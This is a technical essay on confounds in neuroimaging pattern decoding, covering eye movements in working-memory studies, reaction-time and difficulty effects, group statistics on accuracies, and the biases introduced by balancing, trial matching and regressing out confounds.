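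The drift need not be large. Horton and Hoyt estimated in 1991 that human V1 has about $17.3/(E+0.75)$ mm of cortex for each degree of the visual field at a distance of $E$ degrees from the centre of gaze. Duan and Curtis's fixation dot had a radius of 0.4°, and at that distance the formula gives about 15 mm per degree. A gaze shift of 0.23° would therefore move the image of the dot's edge about 3.5 mm across V1, more than the width of one of their 2.5 mm voxels. At 5° from the centre of gaze, the same shift would move an image about 0.7 mm.

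Eye movements can also affect decoding without changing the input to V1. Parietal and frontal areas that control the eyes carry signals about where a person is looking or is about to look, and a classifier trained on those areas could use them. There is also a voltage between the front and back of the eye, so its rotation disturbs recordings of the brain's electric and magnetic fields. This disturbance does not affect fMRI decoding, but eye-control signals and changes in V1's input can.

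### Gaze that follows the remembered item

In *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018) found the problem in their own data. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Participants saw a grating at one of three orientations for about a fifth of a second. Over the next eight seconds, they either kept it in mind or mentally rotated it by 60°, 120° or 180°.

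The classifier used the MEG signals to give the remembered orientation an average probability of about 37% throughout the delay, where guessing would give 33.3%. Mostert and colleagues then ran the same analysis on just the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes and got a very similar result. People tended to look along the axis of the grating, although the researchers had told them to keep their eyes still. The average shift was 0.23°, but it reached 1.5° in some people.

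In the rotation trials, gaze moved toward the position for a grating rotated by 60°, but no further when people had to rotate the image by more than that. If people had simply moved their eyes in response to the stimulus and left them there, gaze would have continued to match the original grating.

The gaze result was only marginally significant (p = 0.069 for the trials without rotation), so it does not establish that eye movements fully explained the MEG decoding. But even after the researchers had tried to remove eye signals from the recordings, the sources that contributed to the classifier included a frontal one that resembled the eyes. They decided they could not defend their original interpretation.

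Stronger evidence that gaze carries information about a remembered orientation comes from a study without brain recordings. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer (2023), in *Geometry of visuospatial working memory information in miniature gaze patterns*, tracked the eyes of 41 people who remembered the orientations of pictured objects, such as a lighthouse or a table. Each trial showed two objects, and a spoken cue then indicated which orientation to remember. Participants were penalized if live eye tracking showed that they had looked away from the central dot. Gaze stayed mostly within 1° of the dot, but its average positions for the 16 orientations formed a circle 0.2° to 0.3° across. About half a second after the cue, the information in gaze about the cued orientation began to increase, and it kept increasing until the test, while information about the other orientation faded.

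This weakens two of the fMRI experiments' controls. Harrison and Tong's cue ruled out a lingering response to the stimuli, but it cannot rule out eye movements if gaze follows the cued item. Transfer between different stimuli does not rule them out either. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer found that gaze depended on the object while people were looking at it, and later became more similar across objects with the same orientation. A classifier that relied on gaze could therefore fail to transfer between stimuli during viewing but succeed during memory, the pattern Kwak and Curtis found for gratings and dots.

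### What gaze recordings can rule out

Kwak and Curtis recorded eye movements in the scanner and concluded that gaze could not explain their decoding. During the delay, 95.74% of the eye positions were within 2° of the centre. This excludes large eye movements, but not a shift of 0.23°, which is almost nine times smaller than that limit.

They also correlated the remembered angle with the direction of gaze from the centre. The average correlation across the 11 people was 0.03 (p = 0.118), with a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. A correlation this small can occur even when gaze carries the remembered orientation. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer correlated the direction of tiny jumps of the eye with the remembered orientation and found only 0.01 in the first delay and 0.03 in the second, although gaze position clearly carried the orientation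 in both. The two measures differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Also, a person who remembers a vertical grating may look up on one trial and down on the next, and these movements cancel unless the analysis treats opposite directions as equivalent.

A better check is to train the same kind of classifier on eye positions as on voxels, as Mostert and colleagues did. If the gaze classifier fails despite plenty of precise data, gaze is an unlikely explanation. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer list several studies in which this kind of control found nothing, so not every experiment has a detectable gaze confound. If the gaze classifier succeeds, the brain classifier may still be using something else, and comparing how decoding and gaze change over time can help. Foster and colleagues (2016) used electroencephalography, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, and found that decoding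 of the remembered item became weaker during the trial while the eyes moved further from the centre. If gaze had been the source, decoding should have improved.

Mostert and colleagues recommend training the classifier on separate trials in which gaze does not vary with orientation. They trained theirs on gratings that people viewed while watching the fixation dot for a flicker. In the memory task, this classifier decoded the orientation for only about one second after the grating appeared, instead of throughout the delay. One would expect this if eye movements had produced the later decoding, but also if the brain stored the memory in a different format from the viewed grating. The later fMRI work makes the second explanation more plausible.

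The remedy may be less reliable in fMRI than it seems. Mostert and colleagues accept that such a classifier can still respond to eye signals, but expect the effects to differ between people and cancel out in the group. However, a radial map is similar in everyone, so the effects may not cancel out. If a classifier has learned that activity above or below the centre of gaze means "vertical", and people look up or down when they remember a vertical grating, the displaced fixation dot will tend to push the classifier toward the correct answer in each person. The dot would mainly affect voxels near the centre of gaze, so leaving those voxels out would be a useful further test.

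### Gaze as part of the memory

One reply is that gaze is not a contaminant, because the eyes move as they do only because the person is remembering something. Researchers who study gaze increasingly use it to study memory. In *Sparse Spatial Scaffolding for Visual Working Memory*, people memorized four coloured bars, and the fixation dot then changed colour to indicate which bar they would need. Small shifts in gaze reflected the direction and distance of that bar's original location, and the researchers treated these shifts as a measure of how people organize memory in space.

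The reply is correct about what gaze can reveal, but that does not show that V1 stores the memory. If a memory held elsewhere moves the eyes, and the movement changes the image that reaches V1, a classifier can decode the memory from V1 even though V1 does not store it. If people move their eyes more consistently when they remember well, decoding would also be better on those trials. Mostert and colleagues point out that eye movements during imagery are associated with better performance, so a correlation between decoding and memory accuracy cannot distinguish storage in V1 from an effect of eye movements.

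Attention may instead cause both the V1 pattern and the eye movements. A person may remember an angle by attending to the places along it, and attention to a place both raises activity in the corresponding part of V1 and produces tiny eye movements toward it. Linde-Domingo and Spitzer favour an explanation of this kind for their gaze patterns, and think the movements may play little or no part in memory. In that case the line in V1 would be a real effect of remembering, and gaze would be a by-product. Gaze recordings alone cannot distinguish this from an effect of the eye movements on V1, because gaze and the V1 pattern would vary together in either case.

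The colour results of Serences and colleagues are some of the best evidence that eye movements do not fully explain successful decoding. V1 patterns distinguished remembered colours as well as orientations, although there is no obvious direction in which to look when remembering red rather than green. These results do not show what the classifier used for orientation, because people could naturally look along a remembered orientation.

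A more direct test for orientation is to show the grating to one side of the fixation dot. Mostert and colleagues suggest this would also weaken the tendency to look along the grating. An eye movement shifts the retinal image for both hemispheres, as Kamitani and Tong noted in their control for viewed gratings. If the remembered orientation can be decoded only from the hemisphere opposite the grating, eye movements probably don't explain the result. If it can be decoded from both hemispheres, the test is inconclusive, because a memory could also spread across the visual field.

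## Reaction time and difficulty differences between conditions

Eye movements are a plausible confound mainly when the remembered or viewed item has a direction in space, but difficulty can differ between almost any two conditions. If people sort pictures by colour under one rule and by shape under another, most will find one rule a little harder and respond a little later when using it. A difference in difficulty let a classifier succeed in the earlier two-voxel example.

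### How extra time enlarges the BOLD signal

Electrode recordings show that neurons involved in a decision often stay active until the subject responds. Because the BOLD signal adds up roughly linearly over time, a slower decision should produce a larger signal even if the neurons fire at the same rate. A region that is active for 0.9 seconds instead of 0.8 should give about 12.5% more signal.

Grinband, Wager and colleagues (2008), in *Detection of time-varying signals in event-related fMRI designs*, tested whether fMRI can detect differences in such brief activity. They used flashing checkerboards rather than a decision task so that they could control exactly how long the visual cortex was active. One person watched checkerboards that either lasted between 0.25 and 3.5 seconds at a fixed, faint contrast or varied in contrast and always lasted 0.25 seconds. Increasing either the duration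 or the contrast produced a larger response. The response also peaked about 0.7 seconds later for each extra second of stimulation, but contrast did not affect when it peaked.

A pattern decoder usually can't distinguish longer activity from stronger activity, although researchers can in principle, because it receives only one number per voxel for each trial or block, the estimated size of the response. Most of the effect of duration ends up in that number. In simulations with decisions that lasted 0.84 seconds on average, Grinband and colleagues attributed 88% of the error from ignoring duration to the size of the response and 12% to its shape.

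A small difference in reaction time can support good decoding. Suppose one rule takes 0.1 seconds longer than the other, as above, and the noise on a single trial has a standard deviation of half the average response. The average responses to the two rules then differ by 0.25 standard deviations, and an ideal classifier with one voxel gets 55% of single trials right (Φ(0.125)). Many studies average trials before decoding. If each pattern averages 16 trials with independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise falls to a quarter of its single-trial value. The responses then differ by one standard deviation, and accuracy rises to about 69% (Φ(0.5)).

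Researchers usually have the data to check for reaction time differences between conditions. Grinband and colleagues surveyed 170 fMRI papers from the first five months of 2007. Among the studies that modelled individual events and drew conclusions about decisions, 82% recorded reaction times, but only 9% used them to model brain activity.

*BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* points out that researchers more often match conditions on accuracy than on reaction time, for instance by analysing only correct trials. Conditions with equal accuracy can still differ in reaction time, because people can often avoid errors by slowing down. The blog post *time-on-task effects in fMRI research* (2010) gives the example of adolescents with ADHD who make more errors than other adolescents on a test of inhibitory control. Psychologists would compare the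 groups' reaction times before interpreting the difference.

### Where difficulty changes activity

The best-known effects of time on task are in frontal and parietal cortex. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* describes evidence that activity there increases with reaction time from trial to trial in tasks as different as working memory, emotional processing and decision making. Researchers also look for codes of rules and goals most often in these regions. Difficulty can therefore explain successful rule decoding in prefrontal cortex more easily than, for example, successful orientation decoding in V1.

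The effect of reaction time can be large enough to account for an established finding. In tasks with conflicting information, the posterior medial frontal cortex usually responds more on conflict trials, which also take longer. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* compared conflict and non-conflict trials with similar reaction times and found no difference in this region. The difference between conditions was significantly smaller with matched trials than in a subsample without matching, so reaction time explained at least part of it, though the test could have missed a small effect of conflict.

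Researchers cannot tell from a reaction time alone what produced it. The same paper notes that activity could rise with reaction time because of sustained attention, arousal or effort, as well as conflict. A classifier can use any of these to distinguish conditions. Two conditions with the same average reaction time may still differ in effort.

Slower trials do not always produce larger responses. *Task-related hemodynamic responses in human early visual cortex are modulated by task* found that when people answered correctly, responses in early visual cortex were larger for fast answers than for slow ones. Responses were also larger after errors, especially on easy trials, perhaps because those errors surprised people most. Difficulty can therefore affect decoding in visual areas too, and an analysis that assumes longer trials always produce larger responses would correct these data in the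 wrong direction.

### Why opposite differences do not cancel in decoding

If everyone found rule A harder, an ordinary fMRI analysis would show more activity for A across the group, so researchers would at least have a warning. But some people may find A harder and others B, as Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) pointed out in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*. The rules would then be equally hard on average, and the group analysis would not show the difference.

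Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two conditions in person $i$'s response, A minus B, measured in standard deviations of the noise. An ordinary group analysis averages these signed differences over the $N$ people:

$$\bar\delta = \frac1N\sum_i \delta_i.$$

A decoding study usually trains a separate classifier for each person and averages the accuracies. With equally frequent conditions and normal noise of the same size in both, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages. Person $i$'s accuracy is then

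$$a_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta_i|}{2}\right).$$

The absolute value appears because the classifier learns from each person's own data which condition produces the larger response. It assigns responses above the threshold to that condition, so it is equally accurate whether A or B produces more activity.

Suppose ten people have a difference of +1 and ten have a difference of −1. The average difference is 0, so the ordinary analysis detects no difference. But $|\delta_i| = 1$ for all twenty, so the ideal accuracy for each person is Φ(0.5), about 69%. A paper could report that the region has no overall difference in activity but that its pattern carries information about the rule. Readers would probably take this as evidence of a distributed code, although the only difference was that each person found one of the rules harder.

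Real differences would vary in size. If they follow a normal distribution across people, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\tau}{2},$$

which is about 58% for $\tau = 0.5$ and 65% for $\tau = 1$. Accuracies in this range are common in published studies of rules and intentions.

The difference does have to be stable within each person. If someone happens to respond slowly on a few trials of rule A in one run, a classifier may learn from it, but the slowness won't recur reliably in the test run, whereas the effect of a lasting preference will. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?*, illustrates this with people who imagine apples and bananas. Someone who had an apple for breakfast might find apples easier to imagine throughout the scan, and someone who had a banana might find bananas easier. Activity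 in any region that responds to concentration would then differ between the fruits in each person, even if the region coded nothing about fruit.

The argument also implies that counterbalancing, a standard precaution in experimental design, protects a decoding analysis of this kind only if researchers do it within each participant. Suppose a blue cue signals rule A and a yellow cue signals rule B for half the participants, and the reverse is true for the rest. Across the group, colour is unrelated to rule, so any effect of colour drops out of the average signed difference. Within each participant, however, rule and colour coincide perfectly, so a classifier can use the colour. The same problem arises if half the group practises rule A first and so finds it easier.

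### Does reaction time explain rule decoding?

Todd and colleagues tested their argument on new fMRI data in which people followed rules that linked stimuli to responses. Several groups had recently decoded such rules from prefrontal cortex. Standard pattern analysis of the new data also distinguished the rules in prefrontal regions, while an ordinary analysis of activity found no difference. Reaction times differed between the rules in individual participants but not on average across participants. After the researchers used linear regression to control for these differences, pattern analysis could no longer distinguish the rules.

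Todd and colleagues concluded that the earlier reports might reflect reaction time, difficulty or some other uninteresting variable. They did not conclude that prefrontal cortex lacks rule codes, which their experiment could not show, because failing to decode something is weak evidence that it is absent. They criticized only claims that a region represents a type of information, and accepted the weaker claim that its activity predicts what someone is doing.

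Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, accepted the argument but got a different result from their own data. They removed the effect of reaction time in two ways and compared the decoding of task rules. The effect was negligible, and how they modelled reaction time made no difference to the results. Rule decoding therefore does not always depend on reaction time, but the confound could still affect other published studies. Its importance depends on how much reaction times differ within each person, how consistent that difference is, and how strongly the decoded region responds to time on task, so researchers would have to check each data set.

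The two papers differ more in emphasis than in substance. Woolgar and colleagues agree that pattern analysis is more sensitive but less specific, so researchers must think carefully about everything that differs between their conditions. But they argue that this is no reason to return to a less sensitive method. That seems right, because an ordinary analysis would miss a real distributed code as well as the confound.

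### When the code causes the delay

Todd's result is also hard to interpret because the way the brain implements rule A may itself make responses slower. For example, the neurons that hold the rule may need more time to settle into the right pattern, which may delay the response. Reaction time would then be a consequence of the neural code, and removing everything that reaction time predicts would also remove part of the code.

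A simple model shows how much. Let $s$ be the neural signal that carries the rule, with an average difference of $d$ between A and B. Suppose reaction time depends on this signal and on unrelated variation, and the scanner measures the signal with noise of its own. If $R^2$ is the share of the variance in reaction time that comes from $s$, subtracting the best straight-line prediction from reaction time leaves a difference of

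$$d\,(1-R^2).$$

If the signal accounts for half the variance in reaction time, the correction halves the difference between the rules. When most of the noise comes from the scanner, a difference of one standard deviation shrinks to about half a standard deviation, and the best possible decoding accuracy falls from 69% to 60%. In a small study, this could make a significant result non-significant even though the code was real.

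The correction removes less of a code that is unrelated to the delay. The share it removes equals the squared correlation between rule and reaction time. For a difference of 100 milliseconds between the rules and a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds within each, that share is about 3% on single trials. It grows to about 31% when each data point averages 16 trials, because averaging reduces the unrelated variation in reaction time but not the difference between the rules.

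If decoding disappears after a single-trial correction for reaction time, a strong rule code unrelated to reaction time probably doesn't explain the original success. A confound and a rule code that causes the delay both remain possible. Regression cannot distinguish them, because both predict that activity and reaction time will vary together. Whether the distinction matters depends on the claim. If prefrontal neurons simply stay active longer under rule A, their activity does carry information about which rule is in force, but calling this a code for the rule's content would be misleading, since any harder rule would produce the same change.

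Some researchers avoid the problem by testing whether reaction time can be decoded. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to decode whether people were making judgements about themselves or someone else. Accuracy was 63.14%, but people took longer over judgements about themselves. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish blocks with short and long average reaction times. Its accuracy was 51.71%, which was not significantly above 50% and was significantly below the accuracy for decoding self versus other.

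This check removes nothing from the data, so it can't delete a real code. It is convincing only if the slow and fast blocks differed in reaction time at least as much as the two kinds of judgement did. If the difference was smaller, the classifier might have failed because there was too little contrast to detect.

*Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* included reaction-time differences in its model of how much activity patterns differed between conditions. These reaction-time differences explained no additional variation, and including them did not change the main findings. One of those findings is also hard to attribute to difficulty. Patterns distinguished the tasks in the default mode network, which is usually most active when people are not doing a demanding task, but not in the multiple-demand network, the frontal and parietal regions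 that respond to many kinds of difficulty. If the classifier had relied on effort, one would expect it to do better in the multiple-demand network. This argument is not conclusive, because activity in the default mode network often falls as tasks get harder, and the evidence for task information there was modest (p = 0.02).

### What a group test on accuracies establishes

The missing sign also changes the meaning of the statistical test used in most decoding studies, a t-test of whether the average of participants' accuracies exceeds chance. The test comes from ordinary fMRI analysis, where applying it to signed activity differences supports a conclusion about what is typical in the population. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) argue in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* that applying it to accuracies does not support that conclusion.

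The argument depends on the difference between measured accuracy and true accuracy, which is what researchers would find with unlimited test data. Measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance, but true accuracy can't, because the worst case is that a person's activity contains no information about the condition, which gives exactly 50%. So if the average true accuracy in the population is 50%, nobody's can be above 50% either. The null hypothesis of the t-test is therefore that no one in the population has activity that contains information about the condition, and rejecting it shows only that some people do.

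True accuracy cannot fall below chance when the classifier is trained and tested on the same pair of conditions. Allefeld and colleagues note that it may do so when the conditions differ between training and testing. Roth, Heeger and Merriam's classifier fell below chance when they trained it on gratings behind rings and tested it on gratings behind spokes.

A minority of participants can easily produce a significant group result. If eight of 40 people have a true accuracy of 69% and the other 32 are at chance (50%), the average is 53.8%. With 100 independent test trials per person, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a typical experiment would find an average 2.6 standard errors above chance. The usual t-test would be significant, and a reader might well assume that the region carries the information in most people, when it does so in only one in five.

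Simulations by Allefeld and colleagues connect this to Todd's argument. They kept the average activity difference between two conditions at zero and increased how much the difference varied from person to person. A t-test on signed differences still gave false alarms at the usual 5% rate. A t-test on accuracies became significant more often as this variation grew, suggesting an effect typical of everyone even though people differed in which condition produced more activity. The rise was steeper with ten voxels than with one.

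They recommend asking what proportion of the population has an effect, and they describe a method that uses the lowest accuracy in the sample. Let $m$ be that lowest accuracy, and let $p$ be the probability that someone without any information would score $m$ or higher by luck. If a proportion $\gamma$ of the population has information, the probability that all $N$ people score at least $m$ is at most

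$$\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,p + \gamma\bigr]^N.$$

The bound assumes the most favourable case, in which people who have information always score at least $m$. To conclude that more than half the population has an effect, researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and check that the bound is below 0.05. With 20 people, $p$ must be no more than about 0.72. If each person has 100 independent test trials, the worst participant must score at least 48%. This is enough, even though it is below chance, because among 20 people without any information, some would almost certainly score lower.

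When decoding is strong, reporting each person's accuracy works about as well as the formal method. With 100 test trials, the standard error of one person's accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so 69% is clearly above chance. At 55%, which is closer to many results for decoding rules, individual accuracies are too noisy to show who has an effect, and the formal method is more useful.

Neither approach removes the reaction time confound. In the example with ten differences of +1 and ten of −1, all twenty people have real information about the condition in their activity. A prevalence test would correctly show that most people have such information, even though it would still come from difficulty.

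### Codes that differ from person to person

Decoding studies should not always keep the sign, because ignoring it lets them find information whose arrangement differs between people. Suppose Kamitani and Tong were right that voxels prefer orientations because they sample the columns unevenly. A voxel in one person's V1 might then prefer vertical, and the corresponding voxel in someone else's might prefer horizontal. The signed average across people would tend toward zero, as it does with opposite reaction-time differences, although both people had real orientation signals in V1.

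Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2016), in *What's in a pattern?*, examine what researchers gained and lost when they stopped using the sign of an effect. If half the participants showed an increase in a single voxel and the other half an equal decrease, few researchers would accept this as a group effect, because it is hard to interpret biologically. Most pattern analyses accept the equivalent result across many voxels. This change in what counted as an effect came with the new method, largely without discussion. The early decoding papers aimed to detect weak, distributed or fine-scale signals, and Gilron and colleagues note that none explicitly proposed that the signals would differ between people.

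To see whether it matters in practice, they analysed scans of 20 people who heard 20 blocks of human voices and 20 blocks of other sounds. They examined groups of 27 neighbouring voxels throughout the brain. One test averaged the signed difference patterns across people, so it required a shared pattern. The other measured how distinct the response patterns to voices and other sounds were within each person, whatever the direction of the difference, and averaged the results. The regions identified by the two tests only partly overlapped. People's patterns were also more alike in auditory regions than in comparison regions, as expected if the responses to voices there have a broadly similar layout in everyone.

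When only the unsigned test succeeds, people may have different codes, they may have found different conditions harder, or their brains may be poorly aligned. Allefeld and colleagues point out that software that fits brains to a common template does not line them up voxel by voxel, so even a code with the same layout in everyone could disappear from the signed average. For the same reason, they do not think that training a classifier on some people and testing it on others is enough to solve the problem.

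Reaction times can help to separate these possibilities. If difficulty explains the decoding, participants who were slower under rule A should show more activity for A in regions that respond to effort, and those who were slower under B should show more for B. The differences in reaction time and activity would then be correlated across participants, even though each averages zero. There is no reason to expect this correlation if the decoding comes from an arbitrary arrangement of rule-selective neurons. If a large sample with reliable reaction times showed no such correlation, that would count against difficulty as the explanation. A correlation would be harder to interpret, because a code that causes the delay could also produce it.

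## Correcting for a known confound

A researcher who has measured a confound, such as reaction time, can try to stop the classifier from using it. The common methods are to balance the confound in the design, drop trials until the conditions match, or use regression to subtract its effect from every voxel. Each can distort the accuracy in its own way, and some push it below chance.

Adding the confound to the classifier as an extra feature does not correct for it. Researchers do something similar in ordinary fMRI analysis, but there they look at the weight of each predictor, and a covariate can account for the signal due to the confound. A decoder's result is a single accuracy, which tends to rise when an added feature correlates with the label.

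### Balancing the design

If people respond differently to the first and second trial of a run, the researcher can put condition A first in half the runs and condition B first in the other half, so that the effect of order cancels when averaged over the experiment. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) shows that cross-validation can undo this balance.

Their example has four runs with one trial of each condition. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. A voxel responds with 10 units to every first trial and 20 to every second trial, whatever the condition. Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. If run 4 is held out, a classifier trains on runs 1 to 3, where A came first twice. A averages 13.3 in those runs and B averages 16.7, so the classifier learns that a low response means A. But B came first in run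 4, so the classifier labels B's response of 10 as A and A's response of 20 as B. Both trials are misclassified whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

The runs are balanced only as a complete set, so holding one out for testing leaves the training data with the opposite imbalance to the test data. The effect is weaker in real data, but Görgen and colleagues found it in scans of 17 people with six runs each. When they divided the trials into two arbitrary conditions, balanced for order across runs, decoding was significantly below chance in parts of the brain. In a real experiment, this bias could hide a genuine effect.

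One remedy is to hold out two runs at a time, one in each order, which keeps both the training and the test data balanced. In the example, this gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random for each run also gives 50% on average over many experiments. But any single four-run experiment would give 0%, 75% or 100%, so randomization does not correct the result of an individual experiment.

### Dropping trials until the groups match

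Some confounds become known only after the scan. The researcher can then remove trials or participants until the label and the confound are no longer correlated, and run the usual decoding analysis on the smaller data set.

In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), Snoek, Miletić and Scholte tested this and other corrections on structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They decoded gender and treated brain size as the confound, because men's brains are about 15% larger on average and they wanted to know whether local differences remain after correcting for size. Classifiers using brain size alone had an F1 score of about 0.8, and those using the uncorrected scans scored up to about 0.85, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

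Matching the groups on brain size left 117 of the 217 people for the analysis of grey matter and 131 for white matter. The classifier often did as well as before, and on grey matter it frequently did better, though it should have done worse because it had less data and could no longer use brain size.

Accuracy rose after matching because the matching had removed people who were hard to classify. Snoek and colleagues showed this most clearly with a simulated data set, picked for its large effect, in which accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The classifier was wrong about 75% of the dropped cases and only 20% of the retained ones.

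This can happen even though the matching doesn't use the brain data. Suppose that label and confound are each +1 or −1 and agree in 80% of people. A voxel's value is the label minus 0.8 times the confound, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Where the two agree, the confound cancels most of the label's effect, and a classifier is right 58% of the time (Φ(0.2)). Where they disagree, it is right 96% of the time (Φ(1.8)). Overall accuracy is 66%. To break the correlation, the researcher has to drop three-quarters of the people in whom label and confound agree. These people are harder to classify, so accuracy rises to 77%.

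Snoek and colleagues call the increase a positive bias. They are right that 77% is too high an estimate for people in general, but it would be correct for a population in which label and confound were unrelated. They extend the warning to groups matched before scanning, which seems right when researchers recruit unusual people to make the groups match, such as women with large brains and men with small ones. The warning applies much less to an experiment in which the researcher decides what each participant sees and excludes nobody.

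In studies with many trials per person, researchers can repeat the random selection of trials. For example, *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes a decoding analysis repeated on 100 subsets of trials, each balanced for response direction and task rule. Repetition averages out the effect of which trials happen to be selected, but does not remove a shift present in every subset.

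### Regressing the confound out of all the data

Regression keeps every trial. Let $X$ be the table of patterns, with a row for each trial and a column for each voxel, and let $C$ contain a column of ones and a column of confound values. The researcher fits a straight line from the confound to each voxel and subtracts it:

$$\hat\beta = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}X, \qquad X_{\text{corr}} = X - C\hat\beta.$$

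Cross-validation then proceeds as usual on $X_{\text{corr}}$. When Snoek and colleagues corrected for brain size this way, decoding fell significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some of the grey-matter ones. They also found below-chance accuracy in simulated data that contained no information about the label. Accuracy dropped further below 50% as they increased the number of features or the correlation between confound and label. With 1,000 features and a confound identical to the label, it reached 0%.

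That limiting case shows where the wrong answers come from. Suppose each of $K$ runs has equally many trials of A and B, and let $d_k$ be the list of differences between the average A and B patterns in run $k$, with one entry per voxel. If the confound coincides with the label, the regression subtracts the overall average of A from every A trial and the overall average of B from every B trial. The corrected differences must therefore sum to zero over the runs:

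$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{k\neq j} d_k = -d_j.$$

Whatever difference remains in the held-out run $j$, the training runs together contain its exact opposite. A simple classifier that weights each voxel by its average training difference uses $w = -d_j/(K-1)$. In the held-out run, its weighted sum for A then exceeds its sum for B by

$$w\cdot d_j = -\frac{\lVert d_j\rVert^2}{K-1},$$

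which is negative unless $d_j$ is zero. The classifier has learned the wrong sign.

Here is an example with one voxel and four runs, in which the differences before correction are pure noise and average 1.

| Held-out run | A minus B before correction | A minus B after correction | Corrected average of the other three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | −1.33 |
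| 4 | −6 | −7 | 2.33 |

Before the correction, the other runs predict the right sign for runs 1 and 2 and the wrong sign for runs 3 and 4, which is no better than guessing. After it, they predict the wrong sign for all four runs.

With a single voxel, accuracy can be 50% in some runs because a change in the voxel's overall level can put both conditions on the same side of the threshold. Across many voxels, these changes tend to cancel in the weighted sum, while the squared differences add up, so accuracy falls as the number of voxels grows.

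A weaker correlation $r$ between confound and label produces a weaker version of the same effect. Even in pure noise, each voxel correlates slightly with the label by chance. Making the voxel's correlation with the confound exactly zero shrinks these chance correlations to about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of their usual size, which is 76% when $r$ is 0.65. Differences between the classes in the training and test sets then cancel more than they would in independent noise. In a separate simulation without correction, Snoek and colleagues confirmed that data sets with an unusually narrow spread of chance correlations gave lower accuracy.

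They suggest that this bias may help explain why rule decoding disappeared in Todd's data after a correction for reaction time but survived in Woolgar's, where the correction came earlier, when the patterns were estimated. The size of the bias would depend on how closely reaction time varied with the rule in each person.

### Regressing the confound out within each training fold

The remedy is to keep the test data out of the regression. In each fold, the researcher estimates the coefficients from the training trials alone and uses them to correct both parts:

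$$X_{\text{train, corr}} = X_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{test, corr}} = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}.$$

If the confound coincides with the label, the training differences now automatically sum to zero. The classifier then has nothing to learn and performs at chance, which is the correct outcome.

When Snoek and colleagues regressed out the confound within folds, decoding in their null simulations stayed at chance for every number of features and every strength of confound. On the real scans, the score was about 0.7, significantly above chance but lower than the score from brain size alone. Gender could therefore be decoded from something other than a linear effect of overall size, though much of the original success had come from size. Snoek and colleagues concluded that regression within folds was the only method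 they tested that controlled the confound properly.

Researchers have since adopted it for other confounds. *Family lexicon*, which relates brain activity to people and places that participants know personally, uses it to remove the effect of name length. The experimenters could choose famous names of suitable length, but not the names of participants' friends.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes a linear relationship between reaction time and voxel activity. If a voxel responds most at intermediate reaction times, the regression may remove almost none of the effect of reaction time, and a flexible classifier can use what remains. Snoek and colleagues note that a nonlinear regression could reduce this problem.

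### When removing a confound adds information

Regressing out a confound can also leak information about it into the data. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found that this happens with flexible classifiers such as decision trees, which sort cases through a series of thresholds, even when the regression is fitted only on the training folds.

Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and it equals 1 in 50% of condition A and 52% of condition B. A classifier using only this feature can barely beat chance. Regressing out the label itself as the confound subtracts 0.50 from every A value and 0.52 from every B value. The A values become −0.50 or 0.50, and the B values become −0.52 or 0.48. The averages are now equal, as intended, but each of the four values belongs to only one condition. A decision tree with three thresholds can therefore separate the conditions perfectly, although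 a linear classifier with one threshold cannot.

Fitting the regression only on the training data does not prevent this, because correcting a test case requires that case's confound value. The correction shifts the case by an amount that depends on the value, so the shift reveals the value.

Hamdan and colleagues used the label as its own confound to test how severe the problem could be. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A small decision tree trained on data about bank customers predicted who would take out a term deposit with an AUC of 0.75. The correction raised the AUC to 0.98, although the typical corrected feature still correlated at 0.99 with the original. They then shuffled every feature, which destroyed its relation to the label. The AUC was 0.48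 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the correction must have supplied the information about the label.

This extreme correction improved the predictions of four kinds of flexible classifier, each in five to eight of ten benchmark data sets. Logistic regression, a linear method, got worse, as it should. Correcting for confounds that were merely correlated with the label, at 0.2 to 0.8, still improved one flexible method in half of the data sets. Continuous features could also leak if their distributions were skewed or had two peaks, because subtracting an average may move one group's values into a gap in the other's. The leakage increased with the number of features.

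The result can look convincing, as a medical example shows. Hamdan and colleagues analysed 6,016 speech features from 126 people with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The AUC for the diagnosis was 0.71. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised it to 0.86, and removing the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. But removing the depression score from shuffled features, which contained no information about ADHD, still gave 0.84. A clinic using this classifier could therefore have diagnosed ADHD largely from depression, despite the correction.

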